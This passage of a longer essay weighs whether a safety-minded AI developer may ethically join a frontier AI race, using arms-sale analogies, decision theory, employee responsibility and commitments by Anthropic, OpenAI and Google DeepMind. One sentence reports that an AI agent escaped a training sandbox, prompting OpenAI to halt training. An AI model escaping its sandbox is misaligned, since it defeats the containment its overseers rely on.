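Perhaps a rule forbids Careful from acting on its figures even if they are right. In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether any strict rule, or "deontological bar", forbids helping the least irresponsible AI companies win the race.

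He starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders and gives two reasons for it. First, you may be wrong that the killing would do good. Second, far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, so the only stable rule is one that everybody follows, including those who really are brilliant.

An obvious way to generalise this is to act only as you would want everyone to act, but that rule would require Ukraine to abolish its army. Although the world would be better if every country did so, Ukraine would be ruined if it did so alone. Alexander therefore tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine could then keep its army, but Alexander could also mislead his readers for a good cause, since many people online already spread misinformation.

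Alexander concludes that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. Ukraine meets this condition, but Alexander doesn't, because other bloggers' falsehoods aren't aimed at him and don't doom him to lose. He admits that he can't say how much he would have to be losing before he could start lying, and that some people will seize on any sign that a norm has collapsed.

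Alexander concludes that supporting the more careful companies violates no side constraint under this rule. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, and no other group is refusing to support the worst ones in the hope that everyone else will refuse too. But he notes that the rule would also excuse someone who became a concentration camp guard because he would be only 90% as brutal as his colleagues. Alexander thinks that refusing the job requires you to act as if everyone would follow your rule even though you know they won't, and then it is hard to see why Ukraine is permitted to keep its army.

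These cases differ partly in who gets hurt. Ukraine's army exists to fight soldiers who attack the country, while the guard brutalises prisoners who have done nothing. A rule based on this difference could allow the army and forbid the guard's job. Careful would then look more like the guard, since it endangers bystanders. But Careful could reply that the prisoners would prefer the milder guard.

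Alexander's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his second reason for the rule against assassination. If the problem is that too many people trust their own forecasts, the case for a rule gets stronger as more companies claim to be the careful one. Under his final rule, however, those companies count as evidence that the norm has collapsed, so the rule is strictest for the first company to enter and more lenient for each one that follows.

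### What the builder believes

One reply to Alexander is that a prohibition has to refer to the beliefs of the person it binds. Nobody objects to supporting a company that uses AI to help puppies, so any prohibition on supporting a frontier developer must depend on the harm the developer may cause. On this view, someone who sincerely thinks her company is safe violates no prohibition, even if she is mistaken. Her critics should dispute her facts rather than accuse her of wrongdoing.

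That is sensible advice about accusations, but it would be a strange test of what a developer may do. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, says the chance that AI kills everyone is above 10%, and Benton reports that Hubinger means it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A prohibition that depended only on belief could apply to these people but not to a colleague who had never thought about the risk.

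Christensen describes two arms sales in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. In the first, an official approves a sale to an oppressive government despite strong evidence that it will make a difference. It later turns out that other suppliers were offering the same weapons, so the sale made no difference. In the second, an official approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which correctly shows that the sale will make no difference. Christensen thinks both officials did something wrong, although neither sale changed anything.

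A better bar would therefore depend on what a developer would believe after an honest look at the evidence. A manager who commissions tests, listens to critics and still underestimates the risk could be excused for the mistake. She couldn't be excused if she reached the same estimate because a higher one would cost her a fortune. Outsiders may be unable to tell which of these happened, and the manager herself may not know.

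### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Some decision theorists would have Careful consider that other developers may reason as it does. If you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, you can't influence the copy, but it will reason as you do and make the same choice, so you do better by cooperating. If AI companies reason alike, perhaps each should follow the policy it wants every relevantly similar agent to follow. A company that wants nobody to race would then stay out of the race.

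Carlsmith considers this argument that Anthropic should shut down and rejects it. Some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't tied to Anthropic's as a copy's would be, so Anthropic can't treat its own restraint as evidence that they would hold back too. He allows that under some decision theories you might have to follow the policy these companies would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds this less natural.

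This is a good answer about Rival, but it doesn't address the other careful companies. In the table, Rival builds whatever happens, and four similar companies still have to choose. Total risk is 23.2% if they all enter and 20% if they all stay out. It is lowest, at 16%, if exactly one enters, but four companies that reason identically can't pick one without a way to break the tie. Bostrom and colleagues mention one such tiebreaker, a norm under which the tallest person decides. If the companies couldn't communicate, each could enter with a probability of one in three, and total risk would average about 17.7%. So the correlation between their choices doesn't show that Careful must stay out, but it does mean that Careful can't justify entering just by showing that *one* such company would do good.

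Carlsmith's answer also depends on his being right about the rivals. Each company might be willing to stop if the others did, but wrongly believe that the others never would. Their choices could then depend on each other after all. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that states are in one. A developer in a trust dilemma doesn't need an unusual decision theory, because it can try to reassure its rivals. Much depends on whether it succeeds. In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months.

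### Someone else would sell them

In 2014 police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called the gas's British origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen calls this kind of defence the inconsequence argument. People had used it earlier to defend selling arms to apartheid South Africa.

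Hammond's argument claims less than the preemption argument, since he didn't say that British gas made the protesters safer. Glover still thought that anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences would find such reasoning very hard to challenge. He accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thought that people are often mistaken about whether an act makes a difference. For instance, effects can spiral, as when a party loses votes because it has been losing them. The race effect is much like one that Christensen points out in arms sales, where an extra seller can push down prices, so the oppressive government ends up with more weapons.

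Deontologists have less reason to accept the inconsequence argument, but Christensen notes that they sometimes use it. Many would let Jim, in Williams's story, shoot one villager to save nineteen, partly because that villager will die anyway. They would not let him shoot somebody from the next village. Christensen then borrows a variation from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. It would surely be wrong for Jim to accept, even though the villager would be no worse off.

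A developer that was exactly as dangerous as Rival and entered the race for the money would be in a position similar to Jim's, except that it wouldn't intend to kill anyone. Christensen sketches an objection that doesn't depend on that intention, which is that it is disrespectful to treat other people's misfortune as an opportunity for gain unless the gain comes from relieving it. A funeral director profits from death by helping the bereaved, while an arms dealer who supplies an oppressive government profits by helping to oppress people. Careful can compare itself to the funeral director if its figures are right, but not if it has merely replaced one 20% risk with another.

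Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* criticises exporters who would make a sale whether or not it made a difference. These exporters may be right that someone else would sell the weapons, but that isn't why they sell them. The same criticism applies to an AI company that justifies its work by pointing to its rivals but would carry on if they all stopped.

### The replaceable employee

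An employee can often make a better case for being replaceable than her employer can. If Careful left the race, no identical company would take its place, but if one of its engineers resigned, Careful would probably hire another.

She can't excuse herself just by saying her contribution is tiny. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, and Glover holds each of them responsible for one whole lunch. Suppose Careful had 4,000 employees and, contrary to its own figures, raised total risk by 1 percentage point. That would mean 80 million more deaths on average, or 20,000 per employee if divided equally.

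A different excuse is that she is replaceable, so those deaths would happen without her. But then most of the good she could claim to do would happen without her too. A safety researcher who says she makes Careful's system less dangerous must believe her replacement would do the job less well. An engineer who says someone else would do her job just as well has given no reason to take it apart from the salary, and is in much the same position as Jim with the jellybeans.

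Carlsmith compares a company to a vector, a force pushing in some direction, and says that by default an employee should expect to strengthen it. If the company does more harm than good, the employee probably does too. But an employee's own work may push the other way, so he doesn't think Anthropic's overall effect settles whether he may work there. He also considers downsides unrelated to the work itself. His joining might signal more trust in the company than he has, and it adds to the concentration of safety researchers in one place.

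80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* likewise treats such jobs as an important option for people who want to reduce the danger, but warns that some could do substantial harm and that some roles should be avoided. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is harsher, arguing that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, and that if the company did make an important safety discovery, its staff might be legally bound not to take it elsewhere.

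The comparison with the camp guard is fairer to some employees than to others. The guard brutalises people himself. A researcher who only tests Careful's system for dangers does nothing like that, though her presence may reassure the public. An engineer who makes the system more powerful, while believing the company does more harm than good, is much closer to the guard.

Employees also resemble one another more than companies do, so the argument from correlated choices applies more strongly to them. If three hundred safety researchers each stay because one resignation would change nothing, each may be right, but three hundred resignations could change a great deal. Coxon asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. If the most worried people resign, though, the least worried are left to decide what is safe, which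 is the unilateralist's curse again. Bengio, who urges safety-minded staff to leave, acknowledges that those who stay have far more information and resources than the public. The employees who signed July's petition about the pace of AI development tried to act together without giving up their jobs.

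## Conditions a permission would carry

In a well-known example of Joel Feinberg's, a blizzard traps a hiker in the mountains. He breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone thinks he should have frozen instead, but his permission to use the cabin is limited. He may not break in if there is an open shelter next door, he has to leave when the storm ends, and he owes the owner for the furniture.

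If the preemption argument succeeds, Careful's permission has similar limits. Careful may endanger people only because this makes them safer overall, so the permission covers only danger that serves that purpose.

### Less dangerous alternatives

Premise 2 compares building with doing nothing, but Careful could stay out and spend its money on campaigning for regulation, negotiating with Rival, or doing safety research that needs no frontier model. On the original figures, a campaign with a 30% chance of stopping Rival would lower total risk as much as entry does, and so would research that made Rival's system 30% safer. Neither would expose anybody to a risk from Careful. If Careful's entry made Rival hurry, so that total risk fell only to 18%, a campaign with a 10% chance of success or research that made Rival's system 10% safer would match it.

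Careful can answer that it would do these other things better as a leading developer. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) mostly criticises the company, but it grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Careful's answer still has to be true of the particular work it wants to do. A company may need its own frontier model to study how the newest systems misbehave, but not to design a treaty.

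A permission would also depend on what the developer tries first. This autumn the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the advice that people at AI companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, or SURA. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the better companies race ahead, gain as long a lead as they can and then spend it on safety. Buterin thinks this is functionally the same as the cruder plan of making sure that one's own side wins. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. A developer who relies on the preemption argument has to follow a similar order,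 because it can't claim that agreement is impossible if it hasn't tried to reach one.

One way to try is to pause and see who follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody else pauses. Suppose Careful does this, Rival ignores it, and Careful's chance of winning has dropped from 50% to 40% by the time it resumes. Total risk is then

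0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 20% = 15.2%,

so the failed attempt has cost 1.2 points. If Rival had stopped too, the attempt would have saved all 14. The pause is therefore worth trying if there is more than about an 8% chance that Rival will stop. If the best Careful could hope for was a slower race with half the risk, the chance would have to be about 15%.

### A real prospect of success, at the lowest risk

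The hiker has no excuse for breaking into a cabin that won't keep him warm. Likewise, Careful can't justify its 4 points of risk if it will almost certainly lose, or if winning would not stop Rival or make it safer. Nor can it justify them by citing safety work it will never have time to do. On CA23's reading, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause there to do alignment research, and then continue. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead at that point to be less than a month. If Careful's 8% figure assumed a year of such research, a month might leave its system little safer than Rival's.

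Careful must also keep its own risk as low as it can without losing the protection that entry is meant to provide. Suppose a delay for safety work would lower Careful's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. Total risk would then be 11 points from Rival plus 45% of the risk from Careful's system, so the delay would help if it brought the system's risk below about 6.7%. A manager who thinks a death Careful causes is twice as bad as one it fails to prevent should accept the delay even if it lowered that risk only to 7.7%. So someone who gives a constraint some weight, but not enough to stay out, has reason to go more slowly than premise 3 requires.

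### Anthropic's delays in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

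A third step concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's median estimate, reported by Lifland, that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

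If Lifland is right, the pretraining delay reduces Anthropic's lead very little, and the company could accept a longer one. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have thought it would stop competing. But Anthropic could use the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, which would lower the danger even if the next model arrived on schedule. The number of days the model is delayed is therefore a poor measure of what the six weeks achieve. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic has made its weights more secure.

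They also can't easily tell whether the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were only a cover for racing. A third defends the whole approach with a calculation like Careful's. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic hurries and 60% when anyone else does, this reader argues, stopping alone is a bad bet, and it makes sense to keep pace with the others while asking everyone to slow down. That calculation leaves out the chance that Anthropic hurries and loses, and how its hurrying affects the others.

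Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He calculates that even if six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei would like the law to impose a longer wait on everybody, initially 60 to 90 days, but hasn't adopted one alone. Häggström thinks this violates the obvious principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it.

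A defender of the preemption argument can't accept that principle as it stands, because if a delay by Careful meant that Rival won, the delay could make the destruction of the world more likely. But she should accept part of the complaint. To justify waiting 14 days instead of 60, Anthropic has to show that it would lose too much of its influence over the outcome by waiting 60.

### When to stop

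If Rival gives up, Careful has to stop too, because its system would then add 8 points of risk and remove none. It also has to stop if its presence no longer lowers total risk, for instance because Rival has reacted worse than expected.

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company would respond to competitors. The promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

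| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
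| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first promise is close to what the preemption argument requires. A company with a long lead currently has nobody to preempt, so it has no excuse for taking risks it could avoid by waiting. The promise would presumably also apply if all its rivals stopped. But neither of the first two rows covers Careful's position, an even race against a careless competitor. For such cases Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

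The company also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Since the first two promises take effect only on clear or strong evidence, it may carry on when it doesn't know. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says instead that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. That seems right even on the preemption argument, because Careful is the one asking for an exception. Anthropic could reply that if it promised to stop whenever it couldn't see what its rivals were doing, they could stop it just by being secretive. Irving thinks companies rarely act on ambiguous signs of what others will do, so a promise to pause if others do isn't always easier to get from them than an actual pause.

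Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic decides that nobody can build AI safely differs from the condition the preemption argument supplies. Even if safe AI is possible, Anthropic might be making it less likely by speeding everyone up. Nothing in Appendix A requires the company to stop in that case.

OpenAI made a more demanding promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A developer who cared only about total risk would want such a rule, though OpenAI would itself judge which projects qualified.

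In OpenAI's latest commitment, Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. Taken literally, this is a side constraint, because it makes no exception for cases where a rival is about to do so. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the company says stopping had "a real competitive cost." No incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

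In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that certain safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry uses them, and that it might adopt them only if others did. That condition is reasonable for a safeguard that achieves nothing alone. But Rival's carelessness would be a poor excuse for Careful to drop a safeguard that lowered its own risk with little sacrifice, because Careful gave that same carelessness as its reason for being in the race.

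### An emergency of one's own making

Suppose the hiker had ignored a storm warning. He may still break into the cabin, because his life still matters more than the owner's property, but he is partly to blame for his situation. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, similarly says that people who recklessly or negligently bring about an emergency can't use it as a defence to offences that require only recklessness or negligence.

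A developer's case is harder because having made the race worse can strengthen its argument for staying in. Suppose Careful's entry pushed Rival's risk from 20% to 36%. Total risk is now 4% + 18% = 22%, up from 20%, so Careful should never have entered. But if Rival wouldn't relax after Careful left, leaving would raise total risk to 36%. Careful can truthfully say that staying keeps everyone 14 points safer than quitting would, even though its entry made everyone 2 points less safe.

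This worry has precedents. Altman proposed what became OpenAI in response to Google. Amodei led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left to found a competitor. Some critics think both the models and the new company sped up the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front now lead others both to copy its good practices and to race towards superintelligence (Mowshowitz, 2026).

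Punishing Careful would be a strange reason to make eight billion people face a 36% risk instead of a 22% one. So Careful keeps its plea, but it loses the right to present the 14-point reduction as a gift, and arguably the right to profit from it. Its managers remain to blame for entering, as the hiker does for ignoring the forecast. They also can't assume that Rival's risk would stay at 36%. If Rival hurried because of Careful, it might slow down without Careful, and a trial pause is one way to find out.

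### Compensation

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers letting people cross one another's boundaries as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been otherwise. One problem he raises is that people would fear some acts even if they knew they would be compensated, and a scheme that pays only those who are harmed gives nothing to others who were afraid.

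Perhaps Careful should pay everyone it puts at risk, and pay in advance. If we value a life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do, a 4% chance of death comes to $40,000 a person, or $320 trillion for eight billion people. That is nearly three times what the world produces in a year. When Anthropic first sold shares in November, in the largest such sale on record, it raised $81 billion, or about $10 for each person alive.

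Careful could say that it compensates people in kind, because it gives almost everyone 10 points of protection in exchange for 4 points of risk. By its own figures, that is more than full compensation, and it would owe money only to people who get no protection, such as the old man who will die before Rival finishes. But if the figures are wrong, it has compensated nobody. The hiker can pay the owner in the spring, but Careful could not pay anyone after a catastrophe, because the people it owed would be dead, along with its own staff and any judges who could have ordered it to pay.

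For the same reason, liability for damages is of little help here. Amodei wants any federal AI law to leave companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. A lawsuit can make a company pay for a theft or a cyberattack that its carelessness allowed, but the threat of one gives developers no further reason to avoid causing extinction, since they would die too.

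### Ending the race, and checking the figures

Someone who uses an emergency to justify their actions should want the emergency to end. If Careful profits from the race and does nothing to stop it, we have reason to doubt that it is racing only to protect people.

Anthropic has taken some steps. Its June proposal for a coordinated pause included a way for labs to verify that nobody was secretly continuing development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside every frontier company and the longer waiting period. It would also let the government block dangerous models. Lifland's group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it covered every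 improvement from January.

But Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable." Lifland thinks the United States should instead pause AI research first, as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is still a preemption argument, but it makes racing the last resort. Amodei could be right that a pause is infeasible today, but he is one of the few people whose support would make it more feasible, so he is partly predicting something he can influence.

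OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that by September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival labs. He accepted that putting safety first would have a downside, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but propose that the labs agree on limits to how far it may surpass people. A lab would have to prove that its safeguards work before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke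 the rules.

Without outside checks, every condition so far depends on Careful's opinion of itself. When Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with its rivals, its risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Anthropic must also get an outside review if the trust asks for one, though that review may be private. It needs one too if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and in a public review they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic has also given access to the research group METR, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, an unflattering result for a company that wants the industry to slow down.

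Reviewers like these can test Careful's claim that its own system carries an 8% risk, but not its claim that Rival's carries 20%, because they have no access to Rival. Evaluators inside both companies could compare the two risks. That gives a careful developer a good reason to want the law Amodei proposes, and to accept that the comparison might not show its own system to be safer.
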